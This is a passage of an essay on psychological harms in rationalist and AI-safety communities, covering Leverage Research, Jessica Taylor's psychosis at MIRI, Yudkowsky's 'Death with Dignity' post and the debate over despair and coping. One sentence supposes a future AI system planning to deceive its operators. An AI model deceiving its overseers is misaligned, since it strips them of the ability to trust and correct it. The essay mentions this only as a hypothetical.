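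This resembles cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking therapy for examining and changing patterns of thought and action. But few of the staff had any professional training, and the person taking notes might be a superior or a housemate. In a related exercise called "belief reporting", a person resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, interviewed ten people connected with groups of this kind for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). Brennan points out that someone briefly annoyed with a partner might report that they did not love them, and end the relationship.

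Anders argued that controlled trials weren't needed. If a pill made you float off the ground for five minutes, and a second pill from the jar did the same, you would hardly need a control group to believe it. This is right about levitation but much less convincing about calm, headaches or energy, which vary from day to day and respond to what a person expects. When colleagues later came to believe they could read information from one another at a distance, Freeman asked them to stand on one side of a wall and tell him whether anybody was on the other. They brought him examples of their successes, but he could always think of an ordinary way they could have got the information.

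From about 2015, outside teachers introduced the staff to energy healing and "bodywork", a kind of therapeutic touch. Some felt transformed, but others could not work for hours or days after a session. On 4 July 2018 Emily Crotteau, one of the most skilled practitioners, called a meeting about safety and listed harms including fever, nausea and fear. Her colleagues added panic attacks, paralysis and rashes. She recommended slowing down. By her account, Anders then rebuked her for making people less willing to experiment. Anders told Laurenson that he thought Crotteau and her friends were trying to monopolise bodywork. Laurenson adds that bodywork was a quick way to impress funders.

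Later that year many staff came to believe that harmful mental contents could pass from one person to another like germs. They called these "intention objects", and some called them demons. Tee Barnett's working group told him that he was spreading objects without noticing, and asked him to stop seeing a good friend. He refused and left the group. He could not have proved them wrong, because they reasoned that a person who sensed nothing might still carry the objects. Staff remember these months as the "Intention War". On 30 June 2019 Anders announced that the organisation no longer served its purpose, and almost everyone left.

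### Zoe Curzi's account and the replies

Outsiders knew little of this until 2021, when a former researcher, Zoe Curzi, published an essay about it. In passages that Laurenson quotes, Curzi described "many months of near constant terror at being mentally invaded" and wrote that she had prayed for hours most nights to get rid of demons she thought she had caught from colleagues. She recognised many of her symptoms on a list of common after-effects of leaving a cult.

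Curzi also wrote that trainers did deep psychological work on people they lived with, relied on for friendship or made funding decisions about, mostly their juniors and never their superiors. By her account, a supervisor confided that Anders was probably the best philosopher who had ever lived, better than Kant. She also said that people who left agreed informally not to speak badly of the organisation. Leverage had been very good at convincing her that her feelings didn't matter, she wrote, and she needed years to trust herself again.

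A person who had stayed at Leverage for a couple of months in 2014 supported much of this in *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, a discussion on the rationalist forum LessWrong. The visitor remembered people working about 80 hours a week and treating human nature as almost infinitely changeable, but hadn't encountered a non-disclosure agreement or any talk of demons. That fits Laurenson's chronology, in which the talk of demons began years later.

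Former colleagues told Laurenson they supported Curzi, and some were grateful to her, but many thought she had details wrong. One member of Curzi's working group said many specifics were "diametrically opposed" to what had happened. Curzi believed at least one person had suffered what she called a psychic break. The person she most likely meant denies it, and that person's boss remembers them working normally. Laurenson found little evidence of psychotic breaks at Leverage. She notes that nobody claims a professional diagnosed one, but this is weak evidence because Leverage itself tended to look after members in crisis.

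Another former employee, Cathleen, responded with her own account, writing that anyone seriously trying to understand psychology is likely to "discover very strange things along the way". In 2022, Anders published the results of an internal inquiry, which attributed many of the bad experiences to the challenges of an intense, unusual project with "difficult social elements" and to the difficulty of psychological self-improvement. Crotteau and her colleague James Dama, whom she later married, had taken part hoping that Leverage would hold itself to account, and they thought the report whitewashed what had happened. Neither feels fully recovered, and Dama still has panic attacks so severe that he cannot drive.

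In LessWrong's *About Leverage Research*, contributors mostly agree that the group harmed some members. They disagree about whether it was a cult or a group attempting something difficult, whose members should have been free to accept the risk. Leverage did warn recruits that its techniques might cause severe depression and paranoia. But people who accept a risk also need to be able to change their minds later, and leaving Leverage could mean losing a home, a job, most of one's friends and, for some foreign staff, a visa.

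### Jessica Taylor at MIRI

A commenter on Curzi's essay wrote that the established rationalist communities had excellent norms that prevented the sort of thing Curzi described. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, thought this was definitely false and replied with *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clearer thinking, was part of the same social circle in Berkeley.

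Taylor had turned down a better-paid job at Google because she thought AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was more important. She enjoyed the work at MIRI at first, did some of her best research there and does not regret going. The mood changed in 2017, when a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 15 years. The leaders of MIRI and CFAR also came to expect it sooner. By Taylor's account, MIRI then became very secretive, and managers told researchers not even to ask one another what they were working on. At least one colleague remembers no such ban.

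Taylor doubted the short timelines and wanted to publish her own estimate. People around her discouraged it, arguing that discussing the subject openly would bring dangerous AI sooner. One person in the community told her that if she disagreed, she must think she was a better judge of such questions than MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Taylor later added a note that Yudkowsky would strongly reject that reasoning.

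Meanwhile she took on more and more responsibility, until she thought it was "uniquely my job" to solve the alignment problem. Most of her social life was within the community, and much of it consisted of "debugging", conversations in which one person looks for faults in another's thinking. Anna Salamon, who then headed CFAR, did a lot of debugging. Taylor once asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve yourself psychologically until you became Elon Musk, and he said yes. Salamon later clarified that some people had planned this, but that the community usually accepted those who did not change themselves.

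In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break. She had been taking psychedelics as part of an attempt to fix several deep mental problems at once. She believed she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed parts of the world, and for days she hardly moved for fear of harming the people around her. She spent one or two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two weeks in a halfway house, then had months of severe depression. She describes herself as "intensely scrupulous" during this time.

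Taylor asks whether any of this is surprising. For over a year, people had encouraged her to consider that a blog post might destroy the world, and she ended up believing that her own thoughts could destroy it. The similarity explains the content of her delusion better than why it began. People who become psychotic often build their delusions from whatever surrounds them, so Taylor might have broken down in another job with different fears.

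Taylor writes that at least three other people from the immediate circle were also hospitalised, one of whom had worked at MIRI for a significant time. She avoids the word "cult" because she thinks ordinary companies also cause their employees serious psychological harm. She acknowledges that MIRI put its staff under less time pressure than Leverage did.

### The dispute over cause

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, argued in a comment under Taylor's post that she had blamed the wrong people. He wrote that most, and perhaps all, of those who broke down had been involved with Michael Vassar, who had run MIRI many years earlier, or with a group that Alexander regarded as an offshoot of Vassar's circle. According to Alexander, Vassar's circle believed that normal society is corrupt and traumatising, and that people must break free of it through hard conversations and, at least sometimes, large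 quantities of psychedelics. He thought that this combination had caused the psychoses, and that the circle had discouraged people from seeking treatment. He admitted that he lacked hard evidence for some of these points.

After speaking to Vassar, who disagreed, Alexander added an update to the comment. Both men accepted that there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 in one part of the rationalist network. Vassar had influenced some people there, but he might not have been a central member. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that others spread, but Vassar denied it.

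In the same discussion, Taylor reasonably objected that rationalists were mocking Leverage for believing that people could plant harmful things in each other's minds, yet were ready to believe that Vassar could drive people mad by talking to them, sometimes at second hand. Alexander agreed that this was awkward and that he was being somewhat inconsistent. He wrote that he preferred this to forcing his views to be consistent and getting something wrong.

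By then most readers had taken his side. In her follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor notes that her post had more than 200 points before Alexander commented and had since dropped to 61, while his comment had reached 382. Some of the details also changed as people repeated them. In *the speed of rumor* (2022), a LessWrong contributor describes correcting someone about Vassar and psychedelics. Vassar had encouraged the contributor to take them, but at ordinary doses. The other person then recalled that someone who broke down had reported taking high doses, but had not claimed that Vassar encouraged it.

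These explanations are compatible. Psychedelics can trigger psychosis, and so can lack of sleep, which Taylor also mentions. A frightening workplace could have made her more vulnerable to both. Nobody can work out how much each factor contributed, because there were so few cases and so many of the people involved shared the same offices, friends, ideas and drugs. It is also hard to tell whether four hospitalisations is unusually high, because nobody knows how many people belonged to the circle.

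### Brennan's conditions

Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs that have formed within the rationalist community. Some seem to have harmed nobody. News organisations have linked another, the cultlike Zizians, to six deaths. Pennsylvania authorities have charged a member with killing her parents in 2022 and do not believe she acted alone, according to Ramer's *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). On 12 November, Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026) reported that the alleged leader, Ziz LaSota, will represent herself in a federal gun case in Maryland.

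Yudkowsky's early blog posts, known as the Sequences, drew the community together. Brennan reads them as implicitly promising newcomers an art of thinking that can solve their problems and admit them to a small elite shaping humanity's future. In Brennan's account, this promise appeals most to people in serious trouble, such as those who are mentally ill, unemployed or cut off by their families. These people are also the least able to leave a group that mistreats them.

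Rationalists also admire people who "take ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, even when doing so breaks with convention. Brennan credits this habit with the community's early warnings about COVID-19 and AI. The danger is that someone who has stopped trusting both ordinary experts and their own judgement will look for an unusual person to trust instead. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that their group's beliefs did the most damage, but academics who study such groups often give more weight to isolation, lack of sleep and manipulation by a leader.

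Another condition is a belief in overwhelming stakes. The leader of Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, convinced some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, so they should spend any amount of time, money and emotional energy on curing him. Alterman gave up films by the same reasoning, but here the benefit went to one man. AI raises the stakes much higher. Brennan describes people who think that nothing else matters but lack the skills or the health to work on it. Some drift between small grants and badly run non-profits, while others spend their days in tense conversations about their own psychology, trying to fix whatever stops them from helping.

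Members also came to believe they were unusually important. Brennan writes that researchers at Leverage felt like some of the most important people who had ever lived, and that the smallest details of their lives seemed to affect the fate of humanity. Ordinary work tends to correct this feeling, because it is slow, boring and sometimes visibly fails. Groups that spent their time programming, writing papers or building things mostly stayed healthy, while groups that spent it on very long conversations about their members' feelings and motives mostly did not.

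Finally, Leverage's researchers were isolated. They lived together and dated one another, and the organisation handled their meals, transport and even their post. Research groups kept their work secret from each other, so the healthier groups could not check the rest.

Mike Blume had several of these risk factors and did well. He was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house, and he told himself in the mornings that the entire future depended on his getting up and learning to program. He now works as a programmer and gives money to both AI safety and global health charities. Blume thinks people eventually burn out on that kind of motivation, but it helped him for a time because it got him to do something useful that he could also have failed at.

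A closer comparison is within Leverage, where the team that built the cryptocurrency Reserve had the same founder and mission as the teams that debugged each other for ten hours at a time. Brennan's interviewees considered the Reserve team healthier. People who were already struggling may have been more drawn to the psychology work, which would exaggerate the difference. But Dama, for one, joined for a start-up incubator and moved to psychology full-time only when the incubator failed.

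### The mission and the closed group

Much of what went wrong at Leverage could have happened without a plan to save the world. When people live with their boss, depend on him for housing and confide in colleagues as if they were therapists, disputes at work also affect their home lives. In 2018 an employee who was romantically involved with Anders discovered that he had also begun a secret romance with one of her colleagues. Similar things happen in theatre companies and family firms. The techniques also carried risks. Laurenson notes that many intensive self-improvement programmes and meditation retreats make participants sign a waiver that lists psychosis as a possible outcome.

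Leverage's mission gave its staff reasons to carry on when they might otherwise have stopped. Several former staff told Laurenson that they had done things they believed were psychologically dangerous, because they cared about one another and wanted the organisation to survive. Loyalty alone can lead people to take such risks, as it does in armies. But Leverage's staff also believed that their discoveries might help solve humanity's largest problems, and a few weeks of headaches and panic seemed minor by comparison.

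MIRI had a reason for secrecy that few other employers have, which was the fear that a careless disclosure could help to end the world. This caution may have been justified, since some AI research probably is dangerous to publish. But the secrecy left Taylor with fewer people with whom she could check her fears. She also found it hard to object, because objecting meant discussing what she was supposed to keep quiet about.

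Fear of AI was not necessary for this to happen, since Leverage had set the subject aside. Taylor suffered because she had taken on an extreme share of the responsibility, which a person can do with any estimate of the risk. Her view of the danger was not extreme, and she thought human-level AI was further away than her colleagues did.

Most effective altruists, AI safety researchers and rationalists have never joined a group like these. Brennan, who belongs to the rationalist community, calls it "remarkably functional" as a whole and describes mostly mutual support and barbecues with vegan options. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people and just get into more interesting trouble. No figures exist to settle this, and people who study a community through its disasters will tend to overestimate how common such disasters are.

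Brennan advises people to keep work, housing and therapy separate, to have friends outside the movement, and to distrust any long chain of reasoning that ends with one thing mattering so much that nothing else does. Brennan also advises the community to be honest with newcomers about their chances of a job in AI safety, to stop treating life without one as pointless, and to be kinder to members of groups that are going wrong. Leverage's staff had to defend or apologise for their employer at rationalist parties, so they went to fewer of them and lost touch with people who might have noticed that they needed help.

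## "Death with Dignity" and the arguments about despair, 2022 to 2023

When Taylor worked at MIRI, people around her thought that talking openly about dangerous AI could do harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky also tried for some years not to say things that might make people panic. On 1 April 2022, having decided that this had not helped, he told LessWrong readers that humanity was almost certainly going to lose. His post, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", drew more than 500 comments. Over the following year, people in the community argued about how someone who expects the worst should feel and behave.

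Yudkowsky thought nobody would solve the alignment problem in time. MIRI had admitted in December 2020 that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed", and he saw little hope in anyone else's work. Chris Olah, for example, was trying to work out what happens inside neural networks. Yudkowsky wrote that, at best, this research would let someone at DeepMind, Google's AI company, warn that a new system might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers would ask what to do, nobody would know, and the project would go ahead. If DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world about a year later.

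Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of survival at 0%, meaning a number that rounds to zero. He therefore suggested that people aim to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity". Olah's research contributed to this, in Yudkowsky's view, because it is more dignified to ignore a warning than never to have had one.

The post ends with an imaginary reader asking whether it is all an April Fools' joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky replies, before adding that it is also a preview of what he might have to say later. The date gave readers who could not bear the message an excuse not to believe it, and he wrote that they would be happier and less disruptive if they used it. Many readers were confused. A colleague explained in the comments, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and this last answer were jokes. MIRI had not given up, and it did not require its staff to share his outlook. In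 a survey a year earlier, five of its researchers had put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

### Measuring dignity

Yudkowsky defined dignity as a gain in humanity's log-odds of survival. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or p/(1 − p). With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit:

dignity gained = log₂ (new odds ÷ old odds)

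Suppose a project raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2%. The odds almost exactly double, from 1:999 to 1:499, so the project earns about one bit, even though the chance rises by only 0.1 percentage points. Doubling the odds from a starting chance of 50% also earns one bit, but it raises the chance to about 67%, a gain of nearly 17 points.

This explains how the idea could keep people working. If ten projects each doubled the odds of survival, together they would raise the chance from 0.1% to about 51%, but the first five would raise it only to 3%. Someone watching the percentage would conclude after five successes that nothing was working, while someone counting bits would see that the work was half done. Yudkowsky also wanted people to attach their feelings to something they could achieve, since he thought they probably wouldn't survive.

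The safety project that earns the most bits of dignity also adds the most to the chance of survival, because the log-odds rise whenever the probability rises. But bits are a poor guide for someone deciding whether to leave another cause, such as malaria, for AI safety. That person also needs to know the starting probability, because a bit earned when the chance of survival is 0.1% saves 8 million lives in expectation, while a bit earned at 50% saves about 1.3 billion.

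Yudkowsky applied this to his own life. He wrote that he had fought hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, and had knowingly burned himself out "to some degree". A small improvement in the log-odds adds about 250 times as much to the chance of survival at 50% as at 0.1%. He was now taking some time off and trying a little less hard because he thought the chance was tiny. He did not regret the earlier effort, but he had never meant to keep it up forever.

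### Rules for people who expect to lose

Much of the post concerns how to behave. Yudkowsky wanted people to keep improving the odds and to speak plainly about how bad things looked. He said anyone who needed to break down should do so in their bedroom or with a trusted friend, because public hysteria would make others associate the belief with people who can't control themselves. He also told readers not to lie to keep others calm, since people who have been deceived will not cooperate if real hope appears.

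He especially criticized people who reason that if their scheme fails everyone is dead anyway, so they may as well assume it will work. People who do this rarely stop at one convenient assumption. If they make three, each with a one in ten chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a one in a thousand chance of being real. If any unexpected hope did turn up, he thought it would go to people who had stayed realistic about their situation and were ready to use it.

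Outsiders sometimes fear that people who expect the end of the world will do anything to stop it. Yudkowsky replied that he was "relatively safe" to stand next to, because he would not break his ethics for a plan that was going to fail, and he expected all such plans to fail. This offers limited reassurance because it depends on his judgement that drastic acts don't work. Someone with more hope or worse judgement could accept the same reasoning and reach the opposite conclusion. He admitted that he had failed to teach some of his self-proclaimed fans whatever restrained him.

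### Whether the framing demoralised people

One of the first commenters responded with an obscenity and argued that, whatever the odds, trying to help humanity die with dignity was emotionally the same as giving up, and that nobody would work as hard for it. The commenter wanted "a catgirl volcano lair", the community's shorthand for an extravagantly happy future.

Jeffrey Ladish made the same complaint more soberly in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). He granted that humanity was probably doomed and that people should maximise the log-odds of survival, but he found the phrase "death with dignity" demotivating and depressing. His alternative comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which a losing player's "outs" are the few cards that could still win the game. A good player works out what they are and plays as though one of them will come. Ladish said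 his advice differed from Yudkowsky's in connotation, not strategy. Dying with dignity made him think of a terminally ill patient who is peaceful but no longer fighting.

Playing to one's outs is close to the habit Yudkowsky warned against, since the player assumes that a lucky card will arrive. The strategy works in *Magic* because the player knows which cards are left in the deck. Nobody knows the remaining possibilities for AI that well, so a person may mistake a favourite scheme for an out.

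Readers reported opposite reactions to the post. One wrote that it had brought them to tears and asked how to live with the idea that humanity is doomed. Another said that it had finally convinced them to work on alignment, because they could no longer assume that the experts would take care of it. A colleague of Yudkowsky's advised people to try several attitudes and keep whichever worked. Nobody counted how many readers the post motivated or demoralised, and those who lost heart were probably the least likely to comment.

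Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, rejected the premise in *Success without dignity* (2023). He argued that the future could go many ways and that luck might be enough to avoid disaster, and he could picture humanity surviving without having handled the problem well. He thought humanity was not stuck at the bottom of the curve, so extra effort was worth a great deal. He noted that this might sound like telling people to overwork, and linked to his own advice against burnout. Hubinger's and Irving's estimates from late 2026 would also put humanity well away from the bottom of the curve.

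### Valentine's "Here's the exit"

Valentine, who co-founded CFAR in 2012 and left in 2018, thought the problem had a deeper cause than the choice of words. He writes on his LessWrong profile that he realised in 2020 he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". In November 2022 he published the essay "Here's the exit" for readers who were doing the same. He had come close to suicide during his worst period, around 2015 and 2016, and he saw talk of doom on LessWrong growing more intense.

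His explanation begins with a painful bodily feeling that has nothing to do with AI, perhaps an old fear. The person can't stand it, so they escape into hard thinking. AI risk suits this purpose well because it is frightening enough to match the feeling and complicated enough to think about forever. The person comes to believe that they are afraid because of AI. Thinking about it brings some relief but doesn't treat the original pain, so the pain returns and they think harder, much as an alcoholic reaches for another drink. Frightened people also frighten one another, which keeps the community going.

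Valentine's test was whether a person's physical symptoms fit the danger. A racing heart and quick breathing prepare the body to run or fight, so they are useful only if survival depends on what the person does in the next few minutes. He said that someone who has these symptoms while reading about AI at a desk is hallucinating. His remedy was to "land on Earth and get sober". When the thoughts come, the reader should pause, notice their feet and their breath, feel the fear in small doses, and carry on with the day. He thought that people who tried to help with AI before doing this would tend to make matters worse.

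He insisted that he was not calling AI risk unreal, but it is easy to read the essay as if he were. Suppose he is right that someone became convinced of the danger because she was a frightened child. Whether the systems that companies are building will be safe doesn't depend on her childhood, and to find out, she has to look at the systems and the arguments. Optimists have motives too, such as salaries, shares and a wish not to worry, and these don't show that AI is dangerous.

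Motives affect how much weight to give a person's word. If fear has raised the estimates of a hundred people who all talk to each other, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. That is a reason to discount their numbers and examine their arguments directly, but not to think the risk is low.

Several commenters said that Valentine's description did not fit them at all, and that they still expected AI to wipe out humanity. He had written that people often go blank when they look inward because their thinking keeps them from noticing the fear, which would explain these reports. But introspection can't test a theory if both finding the fear and not finding it count as confirmation. One critic pointed out that the same argument would work against a Red Sox fan. Another thought the central insight was valuable but accused Valentine of assuming that everyone shared his former mistake.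 Valentine replied that he had been taking in what was true in this criticism, though he disagreed with much of the critic's account of what he was doing.

One commenter offered a good counterexample to the test, in which a person is locked in a room and will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a five-digit code, and trying all 100,000 combinations at one per second takes almost 28 hours. The person faces no danger in the next few minutes, but it still makes sense to start at once. Another commenter replied that this person needs persistence and a clear head, and that a pounding heart would only get in the way. The reply supports a modest version of Valentine's claim, that panic is badly suited to slow dangers. But "hallucination" is the wrong word for unhelpful fear, which can still be an accurate response to something terrible.

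Other readers objected to his view that people should heal first and work afterwards. One argued that people still struggling with their emotions have done almost all the good and important work in history. Healing can also become an endless project that crowds out everything else, and a commenter who had seen this in themselves and several friends called it just as paralysing as fear of AI. Leverage's staff had spent years removing psychological obstacles before they would start on the world's problems.

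The essay was plainly right for some people, though. One commenter said that it described how they used to live and would have been very good advice. Another knew two people with a similar terror about the environment, and suspected that both had an anxiety disorder that their concern for the planet helped to hide. Anna Salamon of CFAR had described milder cases after talking to a few hundred people who were starting to take transformative AI seriously. Some no longer knew whether they were allowed to buy a hot cocoa, or went to the beach because they had a to-do list item about how good effective altruists avoid burnout.

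### Sabien's "A Way To Be Okay"

In *A Way To Be Okay* (2023), Duncan Sabien writes that it is frighteningly likely he will die before his child's twelfth birthday, and that he has faced this, grieved, and is okay. He does not ask readers to trace their dread to something else. He describes an approach that works for him, in the hope that it will help people who don't have one.

Sabien starts with what he calls fabricated options, things people believe they could have done but never could have. People who blame themselves for not giving more may already have been at their limit, and if so, they did not fail. He then draws on advice he used to give middle schoolers, which was not to put their "victory conditions" inside someone else's head. A child who can only feel settled once their parents admit to being unfair gives the parents control over the child's feelings. The child can decide to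 count something else as winning. Sabien also argues that good years keep their value after they end, such as the nearly two decades when girls in Afghanistan went to school before the Taliban returned.

Sabien then borrows a psychological model in which people are all right only if they have a plan and expect it to succeed. Anyone whose plan requires another thirty years of life will be in trouble if they come to expect catastrophe in ten. He therefore changes his plan, defining himself as someone who does the best he can with what he has, and victory as having done so throughout. The end of the world would still be an immense tragedy, but it could not make this plan fail.

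Yudkowsky also replaced a goal he thought unattainable with one he could reach, but his measure depends on results. A researcher who works honestly for ten years on an idea that turns out to be useless earns no dignity by the log-odds definition but succeeds completely by Sabien's standard. Sabien's standard protects people better against bad luck, but it gives them less reason to ask whether their work is doing any good. He tries to address this problem by including good judgement in doing one's best, and he says he trusts himself to give AI the extra weight it deserves.

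His standard could be dangerous for a scrupulous person, because "the best I could" has no obvious upper limit. Alterman also wanted to do his best. Sabien would call Alterman's extra evenings of work a fabricated option, since nobody can work like that for long, but Alterman learned this only by collapsing. Someone who can't judge their own limits needs a rule that doesn't depend on knowing them, such as fixed working hours.

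### Advice for people working on alignment

In the same month as Yudkowsky's post, LessWrong members Scammell and DivineMango (2022) collected the community's advice in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*. They expanded the collection in April 2023, after a year of rapid progress in AI, and added therapists and coaches. They warn that advice that suits one person can harm another, and include pieces that flatly contradict each other.

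Some writers advise checking the belief before managing the feeling. Justis, a LessWrong writer, compares a hypothetical 2% chance of an AI apocalypse with the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, about 1%, or of cancer, about 14%. People have children and make plans despite those risks. The comparison is a fair guide to how one person might feel about their own death, but an AI apocalypse would also kill everyone else. Scammell and DivineMango caution that the argument needs a fairly low estimate, and it doesn't help a reader who puts the chance at 50%.

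Other writers accept a high estimate and ask how much effort it justifies. Salamon distinguishes emergencies that justify working to exhaustion from those that don't. She thinks AI is an emergency in an important sense, but that most people will contribute more over the years if they don't burn out now. Tsvi, who had watched people give up intellectual play for more "relevant" work, urges them to let their minds enjoy things that need no justification.

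The contributors disagree most about how to feel. TurnTrout, an alignment researcher, says that no theorem requires a person to be glum because the expected future is bad. Yudkowsky argues in an older essay, *Feeling Rational*, that sorrow at something terrible is rational, and says he does not run from his own. The two views are compatible if grief is permitted but not required. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, is excited by the difficulty of the problem, as a climber is by a cliff with no clear route, and recommends neither calm nor grief. This attitude is useful to people with his temperament, but it is hard to see how anyone else could adopt it on purpose.

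Scammell and DivineMango believe that most people need to change what they do as well as how they think. They suggest meditation, deliberate grieving and attention to bodily sensations, and tell anyone with serious mental health problems to begin with a therapist. Several of the therapists they list use CBT, and many charge between $100 and $150 a session. The list also includes a productivity coach whose clients, by her own evaluation, gained an average of 25 productive hours a month. A tired researcher might want that help, or might already be working too much.

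The collection also includes "dark arts", such as deliberately believing something untrue to get through the day, though these are not recommended for everyone. It opens with the opposite advice from Ruby, a LessWrong contributor, that any strategy should keep a person in touch with reality.

The sharpest criticism concerned "heroic responsibility", an idea from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. A person who accepts it treats whatever happens as their own fault, even if they tried their best or somebody else was in charge. One commenter, whose story closely resembles Taylor's, took this seriously and came to feel responsible for every horror in the world, and therefore partly demonic. The commenter noted that therapists teach nearly the opposite, that people should forgive themselves and not depend on controlling others. Another reader defended a milder version, in which someone takes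 charge of a problem they didn't cause, such as protecting a building from heavy rain when a colleague hasn't. That version is sensible, but it leaves out the belief that everything is one's own fault, which is what harmed the commenter. The compilers had warned that people who already felt overburdened might crumble under such advice.

None of this is evidence that the advice works, since most of it describes what helped one articulate person. Scammell and DivineMango end by saying that well-being is useful for solving alignment but, more importantly, is the reason to try to solve it.

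### Where they stood later

Gretta Duleba wrote *Another Way to Be Okay* (2023) as a companion to Sabien's essay, for readers frightened by AI, climate change or political upheaval. It focuses on presence and acceptance. Ruby, who still thought the world was doomed and by then had a baby daughter, published *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), which treats belief, action, attention and feeling as separate questions.

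Yudkowsky had not become more hopeful. In December 2025 he described how he copes in *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, which he wrote at a friend's request and with little expectation that it would help anyone. He regards going mad at the end of the world as a cliché, and he is too proud a writer to act it out. He also reminds himself that the end of the world is not about him. He recalls someone who wrongly thought they were about to build AGI and who, after learning of the danger, began to agonise over having nearly destroyed the world. He thought this person had only found a new way to be the main character.

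Yudkowsky's last method is to decide to stay sane. He believes that people who keep telling themselves it would be natural to fall apart are more likely to do so, and he refuses to rehearse it. He distinguishes this decision from a prediction that he will be fine, which would be a claim about the facts. He calls sanity "a skill issue", but makes an exception for problems with brain chemistry, where medication may work better than clear thinking. The exception matters because telling Taylor that a psychotic break was a cliché could not have stopped it. One commenter objected that avoiding melodrama is the easier part, and that someone who has always hoped to leave a mark on the world still needs to know what to do if the world will not survive.

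In 2022 Yudkowsky doubted that getting people to listen would be enough, because some other company would always go ahead. MIRI (2024) reported that it had become even more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, but relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. It made public communication and policy its top priority. During its next fundraiser, after Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, had published a book arguing for a halt, MIRI (2025) said it was planning projects unlike anything it had tried before.

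## The advice that a person may have more than one goal

Much of the advice that followed "Death with Dignity" was for people who expected to lose. Older advice from effective altruists, that a person can have other goals besides improving the world, applies whatever the odds. Julia Wise, an early member of the movement, wrote two of the best-known versions of it.

When Wise was younger, she writes in *Cheerfully* (2013), it struck her that whether she donated decided whether someone else lived. She told her father that it would be immoral for her to have children, because they would take time and money from better causes. When he said this didn't sound like a life that would make her happy, she answered, "My happiness is not the point." But she had always wanted to be a parent, and within a few years she was bitter and miserable. She and her husband decided that the sacrifice wasn't worth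 a breakdown, and set aside enough money for themselves to afford a child. They had no child yet when she wrote, but her journal showed that she was excited about the future again as soon as they had given themselves permission to have one.

The title comes from George Fox, the founder of the Quakers, who told his followers in 1658 to "walk cheerfully over the world". Fox had been jailed and beaten, so he wasn't recommending an easy life. Wise's rule is to test how much you can give up, and to stop when something makes you bitter. She still gave a lot under this rule. According to The Life You Can Save's *Giving Cheerfully*, she and her husband were giving almost half their income to effective charities while they planned to have a child.

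Bitterness was a clear signal in the decision about children, but it is a poor guide to small decisions. One reader couldn't decide whether to buy a new board game to play with friends. Going without would make them sad, but probably not miserable, and they kept thinking that they could do more. Another reader didn't want to lose their guilt, because it also gave them a sense of self and power.

In 2013 Wise defended her choice partly by its results, because she suspected that a satisfied person helps the world more than "a broken-down altruist". In *You have more than one goal, and that's fine* (2019), she no longer relies on that defence. She lists improving the world, enjoying time with her children, being a good spouse and feeling connected to her friends as separate goals. She makes pancakes for her children on Sunday morning and works on Monday morning, and she sees no sense in making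 either activity serve the other. If she gives to a friend's fundraiser for a sick uncle, the money comes from the same budget as coffee with friends. She has a separate budget for doing as much good as possible, and she applies the "bright light of cost-effectiveness" only to that one.

If someone earns $60,000 and decides in January to give away $6,000, a $50 gift to the sick uncle comes out of the money for restaurant meals, not the money for malaria nets. The donor still has to weigh their own life against a stranger's, but only once a year, whereas Alterman did so every time he thought of watching a film.

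A commenter pointed out that the method doesn't fix the size of the pots. Wise, who then ran Giving What We Can, suggested about 10% of income as an amount that is significant but still compatible with, for example, working for a non-profit. She later wrote that she should have been clearer about wanting people to put significant resources into improving the world. She worried that the essay, which counters one kind of extremism, might push readers who give very little in the wrong direction.

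### Working without "should"

Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, concentrated on guilt as a motive, whereas Wise changed what she asked of herself. In April 2015, under the username So8res, he began a series of essays with *Replacing guilt*. He considered guilt an unhealthy and inefficient source of motivation, and found it especially common among effective altruists. He had in mind, for example, people who feel guilty about stopping for the day unless they are about to collapse.

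Soares thinks the word "should" causes much of the harm, because it makes people treat every alternative as infinitely bad. Someone who wakes up ill and thinks "I should go to the pharmacy" sees only two options, going or being a bad person. If they think "I'd feel better at work if I went to the pharmacy", they can compare two finite drawbacks, an awkward errand and a day of feeling ill.

His remedy in *Not because you should* is to stop doing things just because one should. When a friend struggled to make herself clean her room, he asked whether she had considered not forcing herself. He reasoned that either she would find she didn't mind the mess, or some part of her would start to worry and she could then clean the room because she wanted it clean. He treats charity the same way. A person who wants an ice cream but thinks they should give the money to the Against Malaria Foundation can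 drop the "should" and see what they still want. He expects most such people to find that they want both, and they can then weigh the two or look for a way to have both.

Soares concedes that some people will do less good without the pressure, but he expects that the world loses far more charity when people mistake their own altruistic wishes for outside obligations and come to resent them. He has no figures for either group. His method also assumes that nothing outside a person makes an act right, so it will not satisfy a reader who thinks Singer has proved a duty to help. Alterman's later move from obligation to wish rested on the same assumption.

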